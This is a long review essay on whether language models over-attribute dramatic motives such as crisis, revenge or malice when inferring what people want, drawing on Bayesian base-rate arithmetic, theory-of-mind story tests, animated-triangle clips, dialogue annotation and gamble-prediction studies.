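# Do language models over-attribute dramatic motives when inferring what people want?

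## What over-attributing a dramatic motive means and how it could be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to infer what a person wants from what they type. Inferring someone's goals from what they say or do is called goal inference. It is part of theory of mind, the broader ability to infer other people's beliefs, desires and intentions and to predict behaviour from them. One suspicion is that the models over-attribute dramatic motives, meaning goals that are high-stakes, emotionally charged or typical of a plot, such as revenge, self-harm, conspiracy or a historic mission. They would then give too little weight to mundane motives, such as finishing a task, getting some acknowledgement or passing the time.

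A model over-attributes a dramatic motive when it gives that motive more probability than the evidence and the motive's real frequency among people warrant. Suppose someone types, "I can't do this any more. Help me write a goodbye message to everyone." The writer may be leaving a job or planning suicide. If a model leans towards suicide and this writer turns out to be resigning, that error alone doesn't show over-attribution, since anyone who guesses under uncertainty is sometimes wrong. Showing over-attribution requires calculating what probability was warranted.

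### The arithmetic of one message

On the classical account, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, set out, people carry a rough theory of how mental states produce actions and run it backwards, from the action to the mental state that probably caused it. Bayes' rule puts this in exact form:

P(motive given the words) = P(motive) × P(words given the motive) ÷ P(words)

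The first factor on the right, the prior, should match the base rate, which is how common the motive is among people in that situation. The second factor, the likelihood, is how often people with that motive would write those words.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the people who ask a chatbot for help with a difficult message are in crisis, and that 60% of people in crisis use words like these, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people who ask for this help, 100 are in crisis, and 60 of them use the words. Of the other 9,900, 495 also use them. So 60 of the 555 messages containing the words, or about 11%, come from someone in crisis. A person in crisis is twelve times as likely to use the words, which makes them strong evidence of a crisis, but the mundane reading is still about eight times as probable as the dramatic one.

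A reader who learned about people largely from stories might start from a prior of 20%. The same words with the same likelihoods would then give a probability of 75%, so this reader would expect about 416 crises in the 555 messages, when there are 60. Text overrepresents unusual events (reporting bias), so a model trained on text could conceivably have a similar prior.

A reader with the correct prior can still over-attribute a dramatic motive by getting the likelihood wrong. For example, a reader may know that the base rate is 1% but believe that only 1% of ordinary people would phrase a resignation this way, when 5% would. That reader would put the probability of a dramatic motive at 38%. Telling the reader the base rate can correct a bad prior, but not a wrong likelihood, which comes from not knowing how ordinary people talk when they are tired of their jobs.

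### Belief and caution

A model's reply is a poor guide to what it considers probable. If missing a crisis is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, checking on the writer's safety is worthwhile whenever 50 × p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the probability of a crisis. This is true for any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A reader who estimates 11% and one who estimates 75% should therefore both check, so their replies alone don't show which reader is well calibrated and which is melodramatic. Published figures on how often models catch or miss real crises would replace these invented numbers without changing the logic.

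An experimenter can distinguish caution from over-attribution by varying the stakes, because a cautious reader's response should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If a false alarm were as harmful as a miss, the threshold for treating a message as an emergency would rise to 50%. The reader who puts the probability of an emergency at 11% would then help with a resignation message, while the reader who puts it at 75% would still treat it as an emergency. The experimenter could also ask for the probability directly and ignore how the reader replies to the message.

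A third option is to look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), probes separated messages whose writers wanted recognition from messages whose writers wanted an evaluation, although the messages never stated which. One clear example of wanting recognition is the hand-written message "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". The probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 across six models. A baseline that used only which words occurred scored 0.65, so the wording partly revealed the answer. The models carried information about what the writer wanted more reliably than they acted on it.

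A sensible reply is also ambiguous, because it may come from familiar wording, with no grasp of the purpose behind it, as Kunievsky and Evans (2025) point out in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. Their alternative, which needs no answer key, makes several versions of each request by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. It then splits the variation in a model's responses into a share due to the purpose, a share due to the phrasing and a remainder. A model that understands purposes should respond alike to all phrasings of one request and differently to requests with different aims. Across five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, purpose typically accounted for more of the variation in the larger models' responses, though the gains were uneven and often modest. This measure can miss over-attribution because a model can be consistently wrong. A model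 that took every paraphrase of the goodbye message for a suicide note could score perfectly, as long as it treated other requests differently.

### Intention, hostility and stakes

"Dramatic" covers three errors that often occur together but need separate tests. A reader of the goodbye message might infer too much intention, supposing that the writer chose each word as a coded hint when the writer typed it in ten seconds. The reader might infer too much hostility, supposing that the writer wants to make the colleagues feel guilty. Or the reader might overestimate the stakes, supposing that a life is in danger, which requires neither a hidden plan nor ill will.

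Psychologists have studied excess intention most closely, under the name hypermentalizing: reading more intention or feeling into behaviour than the evidence supports. Sharp, Barr and Vanwoerden (2025), in *Hypermentalizing*, break it into five elements:

- overconcern with what others think and feel
- overinterpretation of it
- inflexible certainty about it
- impulsive action on the assumption
- second-guessing of one's own mental states

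Clinicians link the trait to borderline personality disorder and schizophrenia, among other conditions.

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of waving to a friend in the street who does not wave back. The friend may not have seen you, may have seen you and chosen to ignore you, or may even have followed you there to upset you. Each explanation credits the friend with a more elaborate model of your mind than the last. In the paper's formal version, an agent that reasons at depth k assumes its partner reasons at depth k − 1, and it overmentalizes when the partner reasons less deeply than that. In simulated bargaining games, overly cautious agents came to believe that a sincere partner was tricking them, and they lost money as a result.

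The usual test is the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, a 15-minute film about a dinner party. The film pauses at 45 points for questions about what a character feels, thinks or intends. The three wrong answers to each question attribute too much mental state (hypermentalizing), too little, or none. *The next frontier in mindreading?* (Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared six runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with the results of 1,230 university students. Hypermentalizing made up 41.0% of the model's errors and 47.0% of the students'. The overall error profiles did not differ significantly, but the model made only 39 errors across the six runs, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. The absolute counts are more informative. The model made about 2.7 hypermentalizing errors per viewing, compared with 5.7 for the average student. By student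 standards, this older model did not over-attribute mental states on this test, though the result doesn't show what current models do. The test also leaves hostility and stakes largely unmeasured, because an answer can attribute far too much thought to a character without making the thought malicious or momentous.

### What to measure against

We can only show that a reader gives a motive too much probability if we know how often people actually have it. The obvious source is the writer's own account. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while composing it. Asking so soon limits forgetting, but it doesn't help when people don't know their own motives or would rather not admit them. The motives people hide are disproportionately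 dramatic ones. For example, someone who wants revenge has a reason to report wanting fairness. Measuring against self-reports will therefore sometimes make a correct inference of a dramatic motive look like over-attribution.

Later behaviour is harder to fake. If the writer of the goodbye message resigns the next morning, that is strong evidence that the message was about leaving the job. But people often fail to do what they wanted, and one act can serve several goals. The model's reply may also change the outcome. If it asks about suicide and the writer is alive a week later, that does not show the question was unnecessary.

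Most studies use what human readers infer as the standard, because readers are cheap to recruit and always available, but readers are not very good at this task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who labelled the emotions in their own posts, then had strangers and five models from 2023 and 2024 label the same posts. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found 29% of the emotions the writers had reported, averaged over emotion types, and 38% of the labels they applied were right. The models found 50%, and 38% of their labels were also right. The models therefore named more emotions than the readers did, and a study with human readers as its only standard could have scored the extra labels as over-attribution, even though the models' labels matched the writers' own reports as often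 as the readers' labels did.

Human readers can also overestimate emotion. In the Twitter study, independent readers rated the outrage behind tweets about 0.6 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than the people who wrote them had reported. This held in all three rounds, and readers did not overestimate happiness in any of them. Carriere, in a re-analysis for the Institute for Replication, corrected a processing error that had duplicated some observations and still reproduced every reported effect. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more. The correlation was weak, about 0.2, but its direction fits Brady and colleagues' expectation that people who see a lot of outrage come to expect it, much like the story-reader with a 20% prior.

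People also attribute bad outcomes to agents more readily than good ones. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009) reports experiments in which participants more often thought their bargaining partner was a human, not a computer, when the offer was unusually unfavourable than when it was unusually generous.

The most direct evidence on how people guess motives comes from *The worst-motive fallacy* (Walmsley and O'Madagain, 2020). In the study, 323 people read short stories in which a character has one good and one bad reason for the same plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire an out-of-work engineer, both to help him and to have him send misleading messages to her opponent's voters. He refuses to send them. Readers then predicted whether she would hire him for ordinary maintenance work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. This forced choice shows which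 reason they took to be the main one, without asking them directly. Readers also rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good).

The worse they rated a motive compared with the competing one, the more they expected the character to act on it (p = 0.016). They also expected characters to behave worse than they said they themselves would.

In the preregistered replication, which had 967 participants and twelve stories, the worst-motive effect did not appear across the full set. It appeared in the original four stories (p = 0.015) but not in the eight new ones. Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest that the effect was cancelled because the good motives in the new stories were more extreme than the bad ones (7.4 points from neutral, compared with 5.6). They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. They also had to exclude 41% of the responses, mostly for failed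 attention checks and repeat entries.

In both experiments, readers also expected characters to follow whichever motive was more extreme, good or bad. This result is more relevant to dramatic motives, because a general tendency to infer grand motives would produce the same pattern. But the expectation need not be a mistake. As Walmsley and O'Madagain note, someone who could either end world hunger or mildly annoy a co-worker will presumably choose to end world hunger. And because the characters are invented, they have no real motives against which to check readers' answers.

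Walmsley and O'Madagain explain the bias towards suspicion by proposing that natural selection may have favoured overestimating malice, because trusting a malicious partner does more harm than passing up a good one. If they are right, caution is part of what human readers believe about a motive. A test of models needs to separate caution from belief, which would then be hard to do even in people.

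### A direct test, and the nearest thing to one

A direct test would sample real messages as they come in, because a set chosen for its ambiguity has no meaningful base rate. Each writer would say within minutes what they had wanted, first in their own words and then from a list. Models and a separate group of human readers would then see each message with the same context and divide 100 probability points among possible motives. The main result would be the average probability a reader gives to dramatic motives minus the share of writers who had one. For the story-reader above, that is 75% minus 11%, an excess of 64 points. The same calculation for the human readers would show whether models over-attribute dramatic motives more than people do.

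Telling the model the base rate in half the runs would help show whether a wrong prior causes the gap. If it does, the gap should shrink in those runs. Scoring intention, hostility and stakes separately would distinguish errors about each, and varying the stated penalties for wrong answers would separate what the model believes from how cautious it is. Rare motives are expensive to study because a thousand messages contain only about ten crises at a base rate of 1%, so it would be cheaper to start with more common dramatic motives, such as spite in workplace complaints.

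No published study appears to have run this design. The closest are two papers from late 2026 on a single scenario, and they suggest the opposite of over-attribution, at least for hostility. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and either stays silent or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models rate Bauer's motives on a six-point scale and compared the ratings with those of two samples of 125 and 742 people. The models rated the wish to harm or humiliate others 1.07 points lower than people did, and the wish to help 1.13 points higher. Learning that Bauer had reported the fraud raised people's hostile rating by 0.66 points and did not change their helping rating. It raised the helping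 rating in all five models, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found the same charitable profile in four Claude models and in Google's Gemma 4 12B, whose internals they could inspect. Gemma's ratings of hostile and self-interested motives did not differ reliably from what probes read in its activations, so they found no sign that the model internally represented more suspicion than its ratings showed. Its ratings of duty and concern for others were well above the probe readings. Each probe reads only one direction in the activations, so it can miss information stored in another form.

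These results count against a general tendency to infer malice. They are weaker evidence about dramatic motives, since a selfless whistleblower is as much a stock character as a vengeful one. They also use human readers as the standard, and those readers may well see more spite in Dr Bauer than a real person in that position would feel.

Wu and Shi's free-text results show where over-attribution might still appear. People were asked why an insurance employee had acted as he did after learning that colleagues misled customers, and 8.5% to 16.3% of them, depending on the version, named a wish to harm or get back at the colleagues. Gemma did so in 0% to 1% of its completions. When one added sentence gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%, while a control sentence about moving an armchair left it at 7% or less. In the terms of the worked example, Gemma started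 with a very low prior for revenge and updated heavily on a single cue. Whether it updated too much is unknown, because no human participants read the version with the grudge.

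## Story tests: how models explain what characters meant

Psychologists have long asked people to infer what invented characters like Dr Bauer are thinking, and researchers now give many of the same short stories to language models. But psychologists developed these stories to detect too little mind-reading, in young children and in people with autism or schizophrenia, so the scoring does little to measure excessive mind-reading.

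### Four tests, and what a score hides

Four kinds of story recur in this research:

- False belief: one character puts an object in a box and leaves, and another moves it to a cupboard. The reader predicts where the first character will look. The right answer is the box.
- Hinting: an everyday scene ends with an indirect request, such as "It's a bit hot in here" from someone near a closed window. The reader explains what the speaker means and wants done.
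- Strange Stories: a character says something that isn't literally true, and the reader explains why. It may be a lie, a joke, sarcasm or a double bluff (telling the truth to someone who expects a lie).
- Faux pas: a character says something hurtful without knowing better, and the reader has to notice both the hurt and the ignorance.

An overall score on these tests doesn't show whether a model more often sees mistaken beliefs that aren't there or misses real ones. Comparing the false-belief test with its control version, in which the character's belief is still true, does show this. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on a reworded set of such stories. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before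 answering), averaged 68.0% and 68.3%. But o1-preview was right about every mistaken character and only 36% of the characters who were not mistaken, while R1 scored 77% and 59.5%. The older GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5% on mistaken characters and 80.5% on the others.

o1-preview apparently tended to assume that a character in the story held a false belief. False beliefs give these stories their plots, though they are not dramatic motives themselves. An average score would not have revealed this tendency.

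### One faux pas, worked through

In one faux pas story, Jill has just moved house and hung some new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible", adding that she hopes Jill will get new ones. The reader then answers four questions. The first two are whether anyone said something they should not have said (yes) and what it was (the remark about the curtains). The third checks that the reader followed the story. The fourth is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no.

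The last answer settles Lisa's motive. She insulted her best friend's choice to her face if she knew Jill had picked the curtains, and otherwise she blundered. The story never states whether she knew, so the reader has to infer it. Best friends seldom insult each other on purpose, and hoping that Jill will replace the curtains makes most sense if Lisa thinks they came with the house. A model that over-attributed malice would answer that Lisa knew.

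In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave this test and others to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 2023. They ran each test in 15 separate chats per model and compared the answers with those of about 50 people per test. Because the models might have memorised the published stories, they added newly written ones. Including follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part. All three models were almost perfect on false belief. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hinting and Strange Stories, but clearly worse on faux pas, where GPT-3.5 scored close to zero.

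Both GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt, but they failed on the last question. Only two of 349 responses accused the speaker of having known. In the vast majority of errors, the models answered that the story gave too little information to tell.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might have thought of several possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might have ranked them correctly but declined to commit to one, which they call hyperconservatism. They then asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. It gave the right answer every time, which supports the third explanation.

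GPT-4 withheld even a well-supported, mundane inference, which is the reverse of over-attribution. Strachan and colleagues suspect it was reluctant because it had been trained not to make things up, but they could not check this because the model is closed.

### Details that lead nowhere

LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the right answer to the last question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model can score perfectly by assuming ignorance every time. Hu and colleagues compare such success to a robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test without recognising itself. In that test, an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its forehead.

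A more general problem with using stories to study motives is that authors include details for a reason. If a story mentions that a character spent his schooldays alone writing poetry, a reader should expect the poetry to matter. Hurtful remarks and hidden meanings are also more common in stories than in life, so a high prior for them is correct when reading fiction. A model that looks for significance in a test story may be reading it properly, and may not do the same with an email from a colleague.

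One way to meet this objection is to keep a story's suggestive details but remove the faux pas they lead up to, as Strachan and colleagues did with six new stories. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry but has since become confident. At a school reunion, he meets Amanda, a former classmate. In the faux pas version, she tells him she hopes that the awkward poet from her English class isn't coming. In another version she asks, "Do you still write poetry?", which implies that she knows who he is. In the neutral version she asks, "Do you know where the bar is?" The three models and a new sample of 900 people read the stories. The table shows how often they answered that someone had said something they should not have.

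| Reader | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The question itself suggests that someone has misbehaved, and 19% of people found an offence even in the neutral versions, so their answers are a useful baseline. GPT-4 was 4 points below that baseline, while GPT-3.5 was 52 points above it and LLaMA2-70B 81 points above. The suggestive details cannot explain the excess, since people and GPT-4 read the same details. Two of the three models from 2023 therefore saw offences that weren't there more often than people did, but GPT-4, the strongest, did not. The two models did not necessarily infer malice, because the question was only whether a remark was out of place.

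GPT-4's caution also looks more reasonable in this experiment, because nothing in the neutral version shows whether Amanda remembers Michael's past. GPT-4 declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

Scores also don't measure what a model adds to its answer. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 13 stories from an Italian version of Strange Stories in early 2024. ChatGPT got 11 right when running GPT-3.5 and all 13 when running GPT-4, while 54 young adults averaged 11.5 and 51 autistic participants averaged 9.5. Both versions gave long, repetitive and sometimes ambiguous explanations that were not always based on the story.

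In one story, Mrs Rossi tells Giuseppe that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. The expected answer is that this isn't true and that she says it to persuade him. The GPT-3.5 version's answer identified the persuasion but left open whether the threat was real. It added that she might be overwhelmed by the number of kittens and worried about their future, and it criticised threats to drown animals. The answer was too cautious about the threat and too inventive in giving Mrs Rossi emotions that Attanasio and colleagues' account of the story does not mention. This is only one answer, and the GPT-4 version passed the same item.

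In a separate test from the same study, models had to name the character's main emotion in each of 58 stories. They often listed at least three feelings or states, including shock, defeat and a sense of betrayal, even after being asked to be more precise. This suggests that the models tend to list extra feelings, although the scoring did not measure whether those were more dramatic than the right answer.

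### Whether to infer anything at all

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides understanding someone into two steps. A reader first decides whether the situation calls for thinking about another mind (mentalizing), and how deeply, and then works out what is in that mind. A reader can go wrong by mentalizing when there is no need, failing to mentalize when there is, or mentalizing badly. Most benchmarks for language models measure only the last error, because a question such as "Where does Sally think the ball is?" already makes clear that Sally's beliefs matter.

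Wagner and colleagues asked models to state how many layers of belief each question in two well-known benchmarks involved ("Anne thinks that Sally thinks..." has two). GPT-3.5 struggled, but GPT-4o was nearly perfect. A capable model can therefore tell from the question how many layers to consider, and only has a logic problem left to solve.

Over-attribution will often be a mistake in that first decision. Someone who asks when the pharmacy closes usually just wants to know the closing time. A model that considers whether the person is planning an overdose has gone wrong before making any particular inference, and a benchmark whose questions all concern hidden beliefs can't detect this. Wagner and colleagues also recommend tests in which the model takes part in an interaction, as in the rock-paper-scissors game in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026).

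The test based on the dinner-party film described earlier is a partial exception, since it scores hypermentalizing errors separately. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of tests of mental-state reasoning, counts both excessive and unnecessary attributions as hypermentalizing. The film test measures the excessive kind better, because its main questions already direct attention to a character's mind.

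Tests with animated triangles come closer to measuring over-attribution. Viewers describe silent clips, each about 20 seconds long, of two moving triangles. In some clips one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other, in some it only chases or follows, and in some both drift at random. Raters then score how much intention each description contains, from 0 to 5. The random clips are the useful ones because they show no intention to describe.

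Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed twelve clips to nine models that can process images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On the clips with coaxing, mocking or deceiving, the models averaged 2.31, compared with 4.3 for typical adults and 2.9 for autistic adults in earlier research, so the models clearly read in too little. On the clips of random drifting, the models averaged 0.92. The reported gaps between the models and typical adults imply that the adults averaged about 0.5 on these clips, so the models read in slightly more intention than people do.

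The models' scores were too low where there was a story and slightly too high where there was none. This suggests that they had trouble telling the clips apart, since a general tendency to see plots would have raised both scores. A further experiment with four of the models fits this explanation. When they had less information, because they saw only a single frame of each clip, their score for intention fell from 2.65 to 1.96 on the clips with a social plot and rose from 0.98 to 1.48 on the random ones.

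The numbers are rough. The models saw a grid of 16 still frames instead of a film, and reversing the order of the frames barely changed their scores. Language models also rated the tested models' descriptions, while human raters had scored the people's.

### A real conversation

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested models on real conversations, where no author plants details. In each recording, a searcher walked through a building looking for boxes while a director with a faulty map gave guidance over an audio link. After each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, three models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and Gemma) and two people noted what each speaker now believed, wanted and had agreed to do, or wrote "no change". The models and these two people had only the dialogue, while the people who wrote the reference annotations could also watch video from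 the searcher's head camera.

The most relevant count is of unsupported beliefs, which are mental states that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. Over all six dialogues, Claude added 1.32 per utterance, o3-mini 0.56, Gemma 0.39 and the human annotators 0.20. This was the largest difference between Claude and the annotators. Their notes contradicted the reference about equally often, 0.82 times per utterance for Claude and 0.84 for the annotators.

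Kowalyshyn and Scheutz blame ungrounded extrapolation, meaning that the models wrote what would plausibly go with the words without connecting it to the building and what the speakers could see there. They also suggest that such additions accumulate in long dialogues, but their figures don't support this, because Claude and o3-mini both had their highest rates in the second-shortest dialogue.

The additions are ordinary. After a bare "yes", Gemma noted that the searcher knew where a platform and a cubicle were. After a hesitant description of a room, o3-mini attributed to the director the goal of confirming features of the environment. Both examples attribute too much intention, but no hostility or high stakes.

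Some of the beliefs counted as unsupported may be true. One of Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's examples is that the searcher wants to follow the director's directions, which is very probably true but absent from the reference. The count therefore partly measures wordiness. It is also noisy, because language models did the counting. Each model judged its own notes, and Claude judged the people's. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one dialogue by hand, 73% of the discrepancies flagged in Claude's notes were real, but only 52% of those flagged in the people's. Errors of this size could change the gap between Claude and people considerably, but they are unlikely to eliminate a more than sixfold difference.

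### Reasoning models, and inferences that go unused

By January 2026 the classic stories had become too easy for models to be of much use as a test. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, R1 and Grok 3 mini on seven kinds of Strange Story, and none made a mistake on lies, pretence, jokes, white lies or misunderstandings. GPT-5 also made no mistakes on the other two kinds, sarcasm and double bluffs.

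The few partial misses by other models leaned towards the plainer explanation. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen bursts a bag of flour, and his father remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet noticed the mess. In another, a clever child playing hide-and-seek hides in the shed, which is the obvious place. The expected answer is a double bluff, but some models reasoned that the shed simply offered better cover. These are only a handful of answers to two stories, and the models' explanations were not absurd, but a preference for intrigue would have produced the opposite errors.

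The same models did force a familiar plot onto a scene when de Haan and colleagues altered the false-belief test. Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu can see it on returning. Every model still predicted that Adu would look on the chest, and Claude's reasoning summary described the story as a classic false-belief task. People make this kind of mistake too. In Strachan and colleagues' study, 757 people failed half of a similar set of altered stories.

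The standard plot affects the answers of Olmo2 13B, a smaller open model, even about the character whom nobody has fooled. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked the model about the character who always knows where the object is. Its answers changed with what the other character knew and with the use of verbs such as "thinks", which leave open whether a belief is true.

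A model could correctly infer a mundane motive and still reply as if it had inferred a dramatic one. In Saxena, Janzen and Maaß's *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their resulting behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the model must have been biased towards the wrong one. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%.

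Larger models show a similar gap when they answer without reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues showed their nine models a table of blocks, one of them hidden from a person on the far side, the director. When asked to list the blocks the director could see, the models were correct 71% of the time. When the director asked for, say, the largest block, they chose the right one only 12% of the time, and usually picked the hidden block. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the exception and made no mistakes. Asking the models to list the blocks the director could see immediately before choosing raised the average to 59%.

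## Gambles and strategy games: whether models credit people with too much calculation

A model can also misjudge people by assuming they reason more carefully and consistently than they do. Though this looks like the opposite of over-attributing dramatic motives, it can lead to that same error, as a simple gamble shows.

Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × $12 = $6. Someone who always maximises expected value takes the gamble. Real people are less predictable, and psychologists often model them with a "noisy rational" rule, under which better options are only more likely to be chosen:

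P(option) = exp(value of the option) ÷ sum of exp(value) over all options

With values in dollars, 73% of people take the gamble and 27% take the $5.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of people urgently need $5 tonight and always take it, while the rest follow the noisy rule. Of 1,000 people, 100 take the $5 out of need and about 242 take it out of caution, habit or whim, so only 29% of those who take it are in need. A reader who thinks ordinary people pass up the better gamble 1% of the time expects nine of the other 900 to take the $5, and so puts the chance of urgent need at 92%. This is the wrong-likelihood error from the goodbye message. The reader overestimates need by underestimating how often people take the $5 for other reasons.

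### Predicting what people choose

The main evidence that models make this assumption comes from Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They used choices13k, which has 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, and each person answered it five times. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave feedback.

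They gave five models three tasks: predict which gamble one person would choose, predict what share of people would choose each gamble, and choose a gamble as if they were participants. Models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the results for predicting one person's choice, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | With expected value: at once | With expected value: step by step | With people's choices: at once | With people's choices: step by step |
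|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.76 | not run | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When the models reasoned step by step, all five predicted more rational choices than people actually made. The other two tasks gave broadly similar results for the stronger models.

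Part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.94 exists because the human figure uses the share of people choosing each gamble, while the step-by-step predictions were all-or-nothing. But this difference can't explain most of the gap. If the majority always chose the better gamble, and its size varied evenly from 50% to 100%, the human correlation would still be 0.87.

Step-by-step reasoning also brought the predictions closer to people's choices by this measure, because the quick answers were poor. GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers sometimes ignored the probabilities. But the average squared error rose with step-by-step reasoning in three of the four models tested both ways. Part of the models' error was predicting that people would choose more uniformly than they did. For example, if 60% of people take a gamble, a model that predicts everyone will take it is right about the majority but overestimates the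 share by 40 percentage points.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the prompts said that the person had the "goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so the models didn't have to infer a motive, only how well people pursue one. Second, participants' bonus was a tenth of their winnings but never less than zero, so losses cost them nothing. Given a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of winning or losing $20, someone maximising expected winnings would take the $5, but the gamble has the larger expected bonus, at $1 compared with 50 cents. Some of the choices that counted as irrational may therefore have maximised the participant's expected bonus.

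In a smaller check, GPT-4o made step-by-step predictions for men and women of various ages and for a monkey. When the chooser was a monkey rather than a person, the predictions' correlation with expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and their correlation with people's actual choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o could predict a less rational chooser, but did not do so when told that the chooser was human.

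### Agreeing with readers, not choosers

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences, using an experiment published by the psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp in 2017. Someone picks one bag of sweets from those on offer, and participants judge how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes, say, black sweets. Taking a bag with a single black sweet over a bag with four other colours is strong evidence, but taking a bag that contains a black sweet when no other bag is available is no evidence. People ranked 47 such choices by strength of evidence. The models compared the choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues turned the comparisons into a ranking.

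A rational reader would start from the noisy rule above and apply Bayes' rule to find which preferences best explain each choice. People's rankings correlated with this calculation at 0.98. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated at 0.95 with the calculation and 0.97 with people's rankings. In a harder version, with electric shocks in place of sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model's (0.74).

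GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do, but predicted choices that people don't make. Both results make sense if people also overestimate each other's rationality. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict what others chose in the choices13k gambles, so we don't know whether models or people would have made the larger error.

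The difference matters for any test of motives that scores models against human readers' judgments. A model that shared those readers' mistaken picture of other people would score almost perfectly. It would also seem perceptive to its users, because they would be making the same mistake.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and models have changed a lot since. The closest follow-up with a later model is *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), in which models estimated the payoffs of 121 games, assuming that both players played "reasonably". GPT-5 struggled to match people's estimates where these reflected less than ideal play. The slightly older o3 adapted better to what people mean by "reasonable". The models were again compared with people who read about the games, not with people who played them.

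*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models on how well they predicted 10,050 choices that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version of it, trained further to give answers that people approve of. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the aligned model's in 22. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to take the part of an emotional player, did not close the gap.

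The aligned models did better than base models where people had no history to react to, winning 2.2 times as often on simple lotteries and 4.1 times as often on one-round games, where their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution. So assuming rationality works well when people are roughly rational, but poorly once they start responding to how someone has treated them. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity and retaliation. If they are right, the later training makes models worse at predicting behaviour that includes revenge, though their measure doesn't show whether the aligned models expected too little revenge or too much.

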